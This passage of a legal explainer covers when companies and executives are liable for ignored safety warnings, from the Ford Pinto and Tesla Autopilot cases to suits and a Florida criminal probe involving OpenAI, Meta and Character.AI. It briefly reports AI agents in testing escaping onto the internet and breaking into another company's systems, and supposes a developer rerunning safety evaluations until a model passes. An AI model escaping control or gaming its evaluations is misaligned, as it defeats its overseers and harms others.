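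The justices went further in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). Curtis Campbell had caused a fatal crash, and his insurer refused to settle the claims for the $50,000 his policy covered, although its own investigators thought he was at fault. He and his wife later sued the insurer and won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The justices rejected the punitive award and wrote that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. They added that the limit may be as low as one to one when compensation is substantial.

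In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's widow in Oregon had won about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider those injuries when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. A chatbot company's records of other users' self-harm could therefore make its conduct look worse, but jurors could not add those users' losses to the damages. The Oregon courts then upheld the award on a separate ground, and the Supreme Court let it stand at nearly 97 times the compensation, so limits on punitive damages are not completely reliable.

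Suppose a jury awards $3 million in compensation and $100 million in punitive damages. The punitive award would be reduced to $27 million at nine to one, the highest single-digit ratio, and to $3 million at one to one. The jury in *K.G.M.* chose a one-to-one ratio on its own. In a race discrimination suit against Tesla, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Constitution allowed at most $13.5 million in punitive damages on $1.5 million in compensation, a ratio of nine to one.

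What executives knew affects the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, because a court judging reprehensibility asks whether the company showed reckless disregard for safety, repeated the misconduct, or used malice or deceit. A company whose executives read the warnings will find it harder to argue for a ratio of one to one. On $3 million in compensation, the difference between one to one and nine to one is $24 million, far more than the $3 million difference between Florida's two caps. But there is no formula, and a judge could choose any ratio in between.

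### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972, a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* heard that the fuel tank sat behind the rear axle with little room to absorb a crash. Impacts at 21 miles an hour had punctured it in Ford's tests. Ford could have spent $15.30 a car to make the tank safe in a rear-end collision at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run Ford's crash testing, testified that the company's highest managers went ahead with the car knowing that the tank was vulnerable and could be fixed cheaply. Jurors also saw a 1971 company report that recommended delaying fuel-tank protection across Ford's cars to save $20.9 million.

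In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. As a condition of denying Ford a new trial, the judge cut the punitive award by 97 per cent to $3.5 million, which lowered the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages from about 50 to one to 1.4 to one. The California Court of Appeal upheld the reduced award in 1981. It held that Ford could be guilty of malice without wanting to hurt anyone, and that jurors could infer from largely circumstantial evidence that managers knew the test results. Even after the reduction, proof of what management knew more than doubled what Ford owed Grimshaw.

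People usually remember the case for a different document. In 1973 two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, estimated the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks:

- Benefits: 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each come to about $49.5 million.
- Costs: 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each come to $137.5 million.

Ford prepared this calculation for the federal safety regulator, which had supplied the $200,000 value for a life. The figures covered cars and light trucks from every American manufacturer, and concerned fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The law professor Gary Schwartz showed in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford did not use the calculation, as is popularly believed, to decide that letting Pinto owners burn was cheaper than fixing their cars. The judge kept the memo out of the trial.

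The memo came more than a year after the crash, which alone would make it poor evidence of what Ford knew when it designed the Pinto. But Schwartz accepted that there was evidence that Ford's managers had rejected safety improvements because of the cost, and the $20.9 million report also suggests that they did.

### Tesla's Autopilot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that helps with steering, speed and braking. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

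Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom threw out claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation (Fortune, 2025). But she let the jury consider punitive damages because there was enough evidence that Tesla knew of Autopilot's dangers (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla To Face Punitive Damages Claim At Trial Over Fla. Crash*).

The fullest description of that evidence comes from a motion that Tesla (2025), the losing side, filed after the verdict. The plaintiffs cited earlier Autopilot crashes and 2016 statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as evidence that the company knew some drivers ignored its warnings. They also used testimony from a company representative, Akshay Phatak, to argue that Tesla had failed to study how well drivers complied with such systems and how much time they needed to react.

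Tesla replied that it had done such studies. Its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and had added warnings and sensors to detect hands on the wheel. In August 2016 it introduced a "three strikes" rule that disabled Autopilot for inattentive drivers. This defence has a drawback, because Tesla had to show that it had foreseen the kind of misuse that led to the crash. An AI company that describes its safety testing to a jury would have the same problem.

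Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of crash data was irrelevant to punitive damages, because nothing the company did with the data after the crash could have contributed to it. She later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations over that data, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury instructions allowed punitive damages for either intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct required actual knowledge that the conduct was wrong and that injury was highly probable. Gross negligence required only conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's safety. Jurors could therefore award punitive damages for gross negligence without finding that any executive actually knew of the danger.

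In August 2025 the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

The $129 million in compensatory damages was $20 million more than the plaintiffs had asked for. Tesla blamed the jury's emotions and argued that damages for pain and grief already include an element of punishment. If Tesla is right, evidence of what executives knew can also increase compensation, although jurors are not supposed to use it that way.

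Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August, according to a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla.

Part of the appeal concerns how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages. Tesla says the cap is three times its own share of the compensation, or $127.71 million. Judge Bloom tripled the full $129 million in compensation, which put the limit at $387 million, well above the award. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that, under her approach, a company only 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla concedes in its motion that the Florida Supreme Court has not expressly settled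 the question. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla.

The plaintiffs gave up any claim to Florida's higher cap on punitive damages, so they never had to prove what Tesla's policy-makers actually knew or that money was their only motive. The higher cap would have been $170.28 million under Tesla's reading of the law, $42.57 million more than the ordinary cap. It would have made no difference under Judge Bloom's reading. Tesla also argues that the Constitution bars punitive damages from exceeding compensatory damages, which would limit them to $42.57 million.

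Tesla's broadest argument relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeal court refused to let another family seek punitive damages over an Autopilot crash. The court reasoned that the system was state of the art, met all industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. Judge Bloom thought *Banner* was different because there seemed to be no evidence in that case that Tesla knew of the danger. Tesla says the family in *Banner* presented much the same evidence. If the Eleventh Circuit agrees, it could remove the punitive damages entirely.

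### Weighing costs against risks

Companies often complain that courts punish them for doing what the law requires. To satisfy the Hand formula or California's risk-benefit test, a designer must put some limit on what safety is worth. Safety features can also create risks. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case proposed, among other things, automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that this could make cars brake for hazards that are not there and be hit from behind.

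Schwartz noticed the same contradiction in the Pinto case, and an experiment suggests it is real. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave almost 500 mock jurors descriptions of car makers that had decided against a safety improvement. The jurors tended to punish a company more if it had analysed the costs and benefits first. Companies that put a higher value on human life did worse, apparently because the higher figure led jurors to award more. A company that expects this reaction has a reason not to write the analysis down, or not to do it at all.

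The argument is good, but it protects only companies that weigh the risks fairly and act on the result. In the chatbot example, an executive who read a document that estimated a $2 million safeguard would prevent $10 million of harm, and still refused it, could say little in the company's defence. If the safeguard had cost $12 million, the same document would support the refusal, although Viscusi's results suggest that some jurors would hold it against the company anyway.

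Grush and Saunby counted the cost to society, but a company that counts only what it expects to pay in lawsuits leaves out the losses of everyone who never sues. In *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue that punitive damages should make the company pay for those losses too. If only one in four victims of a product wins compensation, the company pays for a quarter of the harm, and punitive damages of three times compensation would make it pay for all of it. On their theory, concealment justifies a larger award because people who do not know what hurt them cannot sue, but an executive's knowledge does not in itself justify one.

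### Who pays if the company is insured

Insurance could defeat the purpose of punitive damages. In *Northwestern National Casualty v. McNulty* (1962), a drunk driver's insurer refused to pay the punitive part of a judgment. Judge Wisdom, who later wrote the *Borel* asbestos decision, agreed with the insurer. He reasoned that if people could insure against punishment, the cost would pass to the insurer and then to the public through higher premiums.

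California follows this approach strictly. In *PPG Industries v. Transamerica* (1999), an insurer refused to settle a suit within the policy's limits, and a jury then awarded $1 million in punitive damages against the insured company. The California Supreme Court held that the company had to pay that sum itself, even if the insurer's refusal had been unreasonable.

Other states disagree. The Tennessee Supreme Court allowed insurance against punitive damages in *Lazenby v. Universal Underwriters* (1964), partly because it doubted that a ban would make anyone drive more carefully. In Florida, a company can insure against punitive damages that it owes only because of an employee's misconduct, but not against those it owes for its own misconduct. If its executives took part in the wrong, the company may therefore have to pay damages that its insurer would otherwise have covered. That could bankrupt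 a small AI developer, and the plaintiff might then collect little of the award.

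## When executives are personally liable to injured people

The law treats a company as separate from the people who run it. Someone who wins damages from a company can collect them from its assets but not from the chief executive's savings. An executive's knowledge of a danger can therefore cost the company millions of dollars in punitive damages while the executive owes the injured person nothing. To collect from the executive as well, the plaintiff generally has to prove that the executive personally did something wrong.

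### The participation rule

The participation rule, which limits officers' liability to wrongs they directed, authorised or took part in, follows from the agency-law principle that people remain liable for their own wrongs when they act for someone else. A delivery driver who carelessly runs over a pedestrian is liable along with the employer, and so is an executive who carelessly orders something dangerous, even if the order was meant to benefit the company. But an executive is not liable for a driver's crash merely because the executive is in charge.

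In *Wicks v. Milzoco Builders* (1983), homeowners with drainage damage sued the officers of the companies behind a housing development. They alleged that the officers knew the development's location would cause drainage problems and ordered the work anyway. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court let the claim proceed because knowingly ordering the work would count as taking part in the wrong. It also said officers are not liable for "mere nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act.

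The plaintiff must still prove that the act was wrongful. Releasing a chatbot is not negligent just because somebody at the company objected. An executive facing a strict liability claim could also argue that strict liability covers businesses that supply products, not the people who work for them.

### Piercing the corporate veil

Lawyers also sometimes reach individuals by "piercing the corporate veil". This makes a company's owners pay its debts because they abused its separate legal existence, whether or not they had anything to do with the injury. A court might do it if an owner used the company's bank account as his own and left the company unable to pay its creditors.

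Courts make it hard to hold a company's owners personally liable. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi alleged that the taxi company's owner, Carlton, had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with only two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that owners may limit their liability this way, and that the pedestrian would have to show that Carlton was really running the business in his personal capacity.

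In *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991), the law professor Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 decisions. Courts had pierced the veil in about 40 per cent of them, but never to reach the shareholders of a publicly traded company. The participation rule, which applies even to executives who own no shares, is therefore usually the more serious threat to the chief executive of a large AI developer.

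### When doing nothing is enough

The California Supreme Court's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986) is the strongest authority for holding someone liable for knowing of a danger and not acting. Frances T. owned a flat in a Los Angeles condominium complex during a wave of crime. After a burglary at her flat, she asked for better outdoor lighting, and when nothing happened she installed her own. The association's board ordered her to remove it because it broke the building rules. She switched off the circuit for the new lighting, which also controlled her original outdoor lights. That night an intruder entered in the dark and attacked and robbed her.

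The justices let her sue the directors as well as the association. They held that directors can be liable without having directed or joined in a wrong if three things are true:

- they specifically knew, or reasonably should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure the plaintiff;
- they negligently failed to take or order appropriate action; and
- an ordinarily prudent person who knew what they knew would not have behaved as they did.

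On its face, this test reaches an executive who reads an alarming safety report and does nothing about it. But the facts were unusually strong, because the directors had left the complex badly lit and had also told a resident who had warned them of the danger to take down her lights. That order looks like participation under the ordinary rule. The court also decided only whether her allegations could support a claim, not whether the directors had been negligent. The California legislature later limited the liability of volunteer directors of such associations if the association carries enough insurance.

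California courts have nevertheless applied similar reasoning to businesses. *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000) concerned investors who took control of a company allegedly built on stolen trade secrets. The appeals court held that knowingly consenting to a company's wrongdoing can count as taking part in it. Many other states are closer to Pennsylvania's position in *Wicks*.

### The claims against Mark Zuckerberg

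Hundreds of young people and their families have sued Meta and other social media companies in federal court in California. In 25 of those cases the plaintiffs also sued Zuckerberg personally. They accused him of concealing the dangers of Instagram and Facebook, not of designing the apps badly. His lawyers replied in *Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss* (2023) that executives are not liable for a company's acts merely because of their position.

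Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first ruled for Zuckerberg in April 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant Mark Zuckerberg's Motion to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* (2024). She applied the law of the 13 states where the plaintiffs had mainly used the apps. The plaintiffs had confirmed at a hearing that their claims against him rested only on what he left unsaid, so they needed to show that he had a personal duty to speak. They offered three grounds for that duty: he knew far more than they did, his public reassurances were incomplete, and he was so famous that people trusted him as the voice of Meta.

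The judge rejected all three because none of the plaintiffs had dealt with Zuckerberg personally. A duty based on fame, she wrote, would fall on "any individual recognizable to the public". Under this ruling, an executive who knows of a hazard does not personally owe the public a warning, even if the company does. She let the plaintiffs try again by arguing that he had taken part in Meta's concealment.

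At a hearing in July, she seemed open to that theory. She said many chief executives are hands-off, but "it's not clear to me that Mr. Zuckerberg is one of them" (Atkins, 2024, *Judge Questions Zuckerberg's Bid To Dodge Liability In MDL*).

The plaintiffs called Zuckerberg "the guiding spirit behind Meta's tortious concealment and omissions", a phrase quoted in Silicon Republic's *Zuckerberg not liable in social media harm lawsuits, judge rules*. They argued that he:

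- controlled both the design of the apps and Meta's shareholder votes;
- knew of the risks, including 2018 reports that linked Facebook use by girls aged 10 to 12 to worries about body image and to dieting;
- turned down safety proposals, and stopped a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery; and
- misled the public about safety.

In November 2024 Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these claims too. The plaintiffs had to allege that Zuckerberg "directed, sanctioned, or participated in" the concealment. *Recapping Three Social Media Addiction Opinions from Fall (Catch-Up Post)*, by the law professor Goldman (2025), quotes that passage. She found no allegation that Zuckerberg had ever told anyone to suppress information. "Control of corporate activity alone is insufficient," she wrote, according to Courthouse News' *Zuckerberg scores win in sprawling case over addictive nature of Facebook,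 Instagram*. Otherwise, she reasoned, he could be liable for failing to disclose any negative report he received, and the law would "dissolve the distinction between a chief executive and the corporation". Those words come from *FTC Take Note* (2024), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen that welcomes the ruling.

The decision is narrower than it first appears. Allowing the filters was a decision about the product, and the judge thought it did not show that Zuckerberg had hidden anything. If the plaintiffs had sued him for negligent design, the same decision would have looked much more like participation. California was also not among the 13 states, so the ruling does not limit *Frances T.*

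The judge added that discovery might "reveal a more active participation and direction by Zuckerberg" in the alleged concealment. Discovery has since produced much evidence about what he knew, including some that jurors heard in *K.G.M.*, where he was not a defendant. Arturo Bejar testified that he sent Zuckerberg data on harm and got no reply. This is evidence that Zuckerberg knew and stayed silent, but not that he ordered anyone to conceal the harm, so it would not obviously have changed the result. A New Mexico judge had also dropped Zuckerberg from that state's case in May 2024.

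### The founders of Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of its chatbots, killed himself. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on an earlier chatbot. According to her complaint, Google refused to release it because of safety concerns, and they left to start their own company. Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI.

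In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the company's founders argued that the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had no authority over them personally. Garcia, the plaintiff, accepted that the usual rules gave it none, but relied on an exception for a company that is merely its owners' "alter ego". Judge Anne Conway explained that this exception requires the same proof as piercing the corporate veil. The plaintiff must show that the owners dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and thereby injured the plaintiff.

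Garcia's complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but it alleged that the founders had set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules and that the 2024 deal left behind "a shell of a company". The judge thought such allegations could "conceivably" support an alter ego theory. She denied the founders' motion for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction.

The judge kept the founders in the case because she wanted more information about whether she had jurisdiction over them. She did not rule that they were at fault or that anyone could pierce the corporate veil. Garcia also alleged that they "personally coded and designed" much of the model, which would be direct participation if true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether they did.

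### The suits that name Sam Altman

Many of the people suing OpenAI over ChatGPT are also suing its chief executive, Sam Altman. The most detailed allegations against him come from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch of the GPT-4o model in May 2024 while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". In their original complaint, they alleged that safety staff had asked for more time to test the model and that Altman personally overruled them.

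These allegations fit the participation rule much better than the ones against Zuckerberg, because they describe a particular decision about the product. Since the case is in California, the family can also fall back on *Frances T.* if Altman knew of the objections but someone else chose the date. However, Adam died eleven months after the launch, and the complaint also blames changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions in February 2025. To hold Altman liable, the family must show that the rushed launch contributed to the death, or connect him personally to the later changes.

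OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). If a jury agrees that ChatGPT did not cause the death, Altman will not be liable either, whatever he decided about the launch.

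Later private suits, including *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), also name Altman. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against him and the company to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 cases and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. The order was procedural and did not address whether Altman could be liable.

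In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, said they "ignored internal and external safety warnings" and accused them of deceiving the public about ChatGPT's dangers, according to The Capitolist's *Florida accuses OpenAI, CEO of deceptive practices* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) reports that the state also blames Altman for failing to put safeguards in place. Texas followed in October. Its main allegation, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, is that OpenAI broke consumer protection law by releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

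Ignoring warnings is close to what Judge Gonzalez Rogers found insufficient in Zuckerberg's case. But executives may be easier to hold liable under consumer protection law than under the participation rule. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue individuals who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it, if they knew of the deception, were recklessly indifferent to the truth, or were wilfully blind. ZwillGen calls this "a very similar standard" to the one applied to Zuckerberg, but it looks easier to satisfy because authority can substitute for participation. Under Florida's statute, courts must give great weight to federal interpretations, so the state may be able to rely on Altman's control of OpenAI together with what he knew.

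Florida, unlike the families suing in San Francisco, may first have to establish that its courts have power over Altman, who lives in California. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), a woman attacked at a 7-Eleven store in Florida sued the president of the company that owned the chain, alleging that he had neglected security. The Florida Supreme Court dismissed him from the case because he had done his job from Texas, on his employer's behalf. An executive can lose that protection by committing fraud or other intentional misconduct, which gives Florida another reason to emphasise deception.

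### Giving the order, or only reading the report

Suppose the chatbot company's safety team asks for a month's delay to install the $2 million self-harm safeguard. The chief executive reads the testers' report, refuses the delay and orders the release. She took part in the decision that injured people, so a plaintiff can sue her for negligence in almost any state. Her best defence is that the decision was reasonable, for example because other staff gave her good reasons to doubt the testers' figures.

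Now suppose she reads the same report but makes no decision, because the head of product is in charge of releases. In a state that follows *Wicks*, she is probably not liable. In California, the plaintiff could argue that she controlled the hazard and that a prudent person would have stepped in. She could answer that she trusted the head of product to deal with it. That answer is good if she received only one report, but poor if the safety team wrote to her again to say that nobody had dealt with the hazard.

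The distinction is harder to draw at a company whose chief executive must approve each release. Signing the approval is an act, and signing after reading the report looks like authorisation even if she never overruled anyone. Several AI developers have published safety policies that require senior leaders to review test results before a release. Those policies may make the models safer, but they also make it easier to show that a particular executive took part in the decision to release.

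If executives are liable only when they order the harmful conduct, they have a reason to stay out of safety decisions. But if receiving a warning were enough, the chief executive of a large company would be personally liable for every injury that any employee had warned them about. *Frances T.* seems a sensible compromise because it holds executives liable if they knew about a danger and could have stopped it, but excuses those who responded as a careful person would. However, if courts read "reasonably should have known" loosely, executives could again be liable merely for holding office.

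### Who really pays

Even executives who lose seldom pay the damages themselves. Many AI developers, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where section 145 of the corporation law lets a company indemnify (reimburse) its officers for legal costs, settlements and damages. To qualify in a suit by an injured outsider, the officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in, or at least not opposed to, the company's interests. Losing the case does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith, so the chief executive who refused the delay could lose a negligence suit and still have the company pay. If she wins, the company must cover her reasonable legal costs.

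A company can also pay an executive's lawyers during the case if she promises to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify for indemnification. This matters because most cases settle before anyone makes a finding about her state of mind.

Insurance may cover liability that the company cannot. Directors' and officers' policies mainly cover claims over financial losses and commonly exclude bodily injury. An executive sued by an injured user may therefore have to rely on the company's general liability insurance, which usually covers officers for acts within their duties. Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI from both kinds of policy, which could leave executives dependent on the company's promise to reimburse them.

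In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), the law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner looked for cases in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or settlements with their own money. They found 13 in 25 years. Outside directors do not run the company, and most of the suits concerned investors' losses, so the figure is only weak direct evidence about chief executives whose products injure people, though the same arrangements protect outside directors and chief executives.

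Serious misconduct weakens this protection. A chief executive who lied to parents about the test results would struggle to show good faith, and California does not allow insurance to cover wilful wrongdoing. Indemnification is also worth little if the company is bankrupt. A judgment against the executive may then be the injured person's best chance of collecting anything, and the executive may have to pay it personally.

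## Criminal charges and shareholder suits over ignored warnings

Executives who ignore a warning may face criminal charges and shareholder suits, as well as claims from the people the product hurt. Prosecutors usually have to prove what an executive knew, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind. Under food and drug law, however, a chief executive can be guilty without having heard of the problem.

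### Guilt without knowledge

Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs but could not reach a verdict on the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without requiring proof that he knew anything was wrong. The majority reasoned that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects people who largely cannot protect themselves, so it puts the burden on anyone "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

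The U.S. Supreme Court explained this responsible corporate officer doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and in 1971 its inspectors found signs of rodents in another warehouse, in Baltimore. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $250.

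Prosecutors had to prove only that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. If an officer produces evidence that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park's knowledge still mattered at his trial. He claimed that he could safely rely on his subordinates, but the letter about Philadelphia undermined that claim because mostly the same people were in charge of sanitation in both cities.

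This is almost the reverse of the participation rule. Park was convicted of a crime for failing to act. If the food had poisoned a customer in a state that follows *Wicks*, he would probably have owed the customer nothing, because he had only failed to act.

The doctrine is less severe in practice than it sounds. As the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025) explains, a felony generally requires intent to defraud or mislead consumers or the regulator. Without that intent, a first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose Iowa egg company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, each received three months, although they said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. President Trump has also told federal prosecutors to concentrate on people who knowingly break regulations and cause significant harm. According to the White House's *Fact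 Sheet* (2025) on that order, offences that require no bad intent are "generally disfavored".

### Stewart Parnell's emails

Prison sentences can be far longer when prosecutors prove that an executive knew of a danger and lied about it. Stewart Parnell owned and ran the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 with 714 reported cases and nine deaths. Many of the food companies it supplied required a certificate showing that each batch had tested negative for bacteria.

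According to the Eleventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Parnell, et al* (2018), the company retested contaminated batches at Parnell's direction until it got a negative result. It also shipped batches before the results arrived, and sometimes after a confirmed positive. For Kellogg's, it took samples from one batch of peanut paste and labelled them with the numbers of future batches, so each certificate described paste that had already shipped. Over about a year, more than 60 per cent of the batches for Kellogg's went untested.

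Parnell's emails were the most damaging evidence against him. When he learned that the test results for one batch would be late, he wrote "just ship it", because he could not afford to lose another customer. When a customer's tests found salmonella, he replied that he was "dumbfounded" and had never seen such a thing in over 26 years in the business. Bloomberg Law's *The 11th Circuit Upholds Longest Sentences Ever Imposed In Food Safety Prosecution* (2018) describes how prosecutors treated the case as commercial fraud. They kept the nine deaths out of the trial and raised them only at sentencing.

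The jury convicted Parnell on all but one of 68 felony counts, including conspiracy, fraud, selling adulterated food and obstruction of justice, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case*. In 2015 the judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison. His brother Michael, who handled the Kellogg's account, got 20 years. Mary Wilkerson, the quality manager, got five years for telling an inspector she knew of no other positive tests in 2008. Food Safety News reported in *Six years of appeals ends with the Parnell brothers still in federal* (2025) that the brothers lost a later appeal in August 2025 and remain in prison.

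Prosecutors did not have to show that Parnell expected anyone to die, because he had lied to his customers about the tests. An AI developer might similarly rerun a safety evaluation until the model passed, then publish only the passing result in its system card, the report on a model's abilities, test results and known risks. Rerunning a test is not a crime, and the first run may have been faulty. But if executives used the passing result to deceive business customers into buying the model, prosecutors could charge fraud without a law specific to AI. A vague assurance that the model was safe would be much harder to prosecute.

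### Which existing laws could reach an AI executive

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only where a statute supports it. Food and drug law covers software that a company markets for diagnosing or treating disease, so the doctrine could apply to the head of a company that sells an AI therapist. That law mostly does not cover general-purpose chatbots. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the Justice Department to try the doctrine in AI cases, and warns executives in industries that the food and drug act covers.

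Consumer product law more closely fits the case of an executive who reads an alarming report and does not disclose it. Manufacturers and importers must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the duty also binds individual directors and officers. Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran companies that imported Chinese dehumidifiers. By September 2012 they knew of fires and of tests that showed defects, but they kept selling the machines and reported nothing for at least six months. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Both have appealed, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). The statute would cover a toy containing a chatbot, but it is doubtful that it covers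 a chatbot on a website.

Section 387 of California's Penal Code applies to managers who have real authority over a product's safety or testing and actually know of a serious concealed danger. They commit a crime if they knowingly fail to inform the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees, normally within 15 days. However, the danger must be one that a listed agency already regulates, which again excludes most of what a chatbot does.

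General criminal law fills some of the gaps. In 2024 Cruise, a developer of self-driving cars, admitted giving federal investigators a false report about a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it paid a $500,000 fine. Homicide charges over a defective product are possible but rare. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three teenagers died in a burning Pinto, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980.

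*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) starts from an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Slabe, a former lawyer, argues that no existing offence clearly covers the incident, because the agents are not legal persons and a company's guilt normally depends on a human with a guilty mind. He proposes a new corporate offence, under which a developer would be guilty if its AI system caused enough harm, unless the developer proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Executives' knowledge would not be part of the offence, but a company whose executives had ignored a warning would struggle to prove the defence.

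### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is instead trying to use an old statute that treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally guilty of it. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier, in which two people died. State prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

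The main difficulty for prosecutors is that ChatGPT is not a person. To convict an accomplice, a Florida jury must find that the accomplice intended the crime to happen. Prosecutors would therefore have to identify someone at OpenAI who meant to help the gunman, or persuade a court to attribute that intent to the company some other way. They have demanded OpenAI's policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, along with charts of its executives and senior managers on three dates, including the day of the shooting. The charts could show who was in charge, but being in charge is enough for a conviction only under a doctrine like the one in *Park*, which does not extend to murder.

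WTXL's *Florida attorney general opens criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooting chats* called the Tampa announcement a "legally untested escalation". The investigation was still open in early September, separate from the state's civil suit against OpenAI and Altman (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). A week later, Uthmeier said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). His proposal suggests he has doubts about the existing law.

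### Shareholders and the duty of oversight

Fines, settlements and lost sales reduce the value of a company. Its shareholders may try to recover the loss through a derivative suit, which they bring on the company's behalf against the directors or officers who ignored the warnings. The law of the state of incorporation governs these suits, and for most large American companies that state is Delaware.

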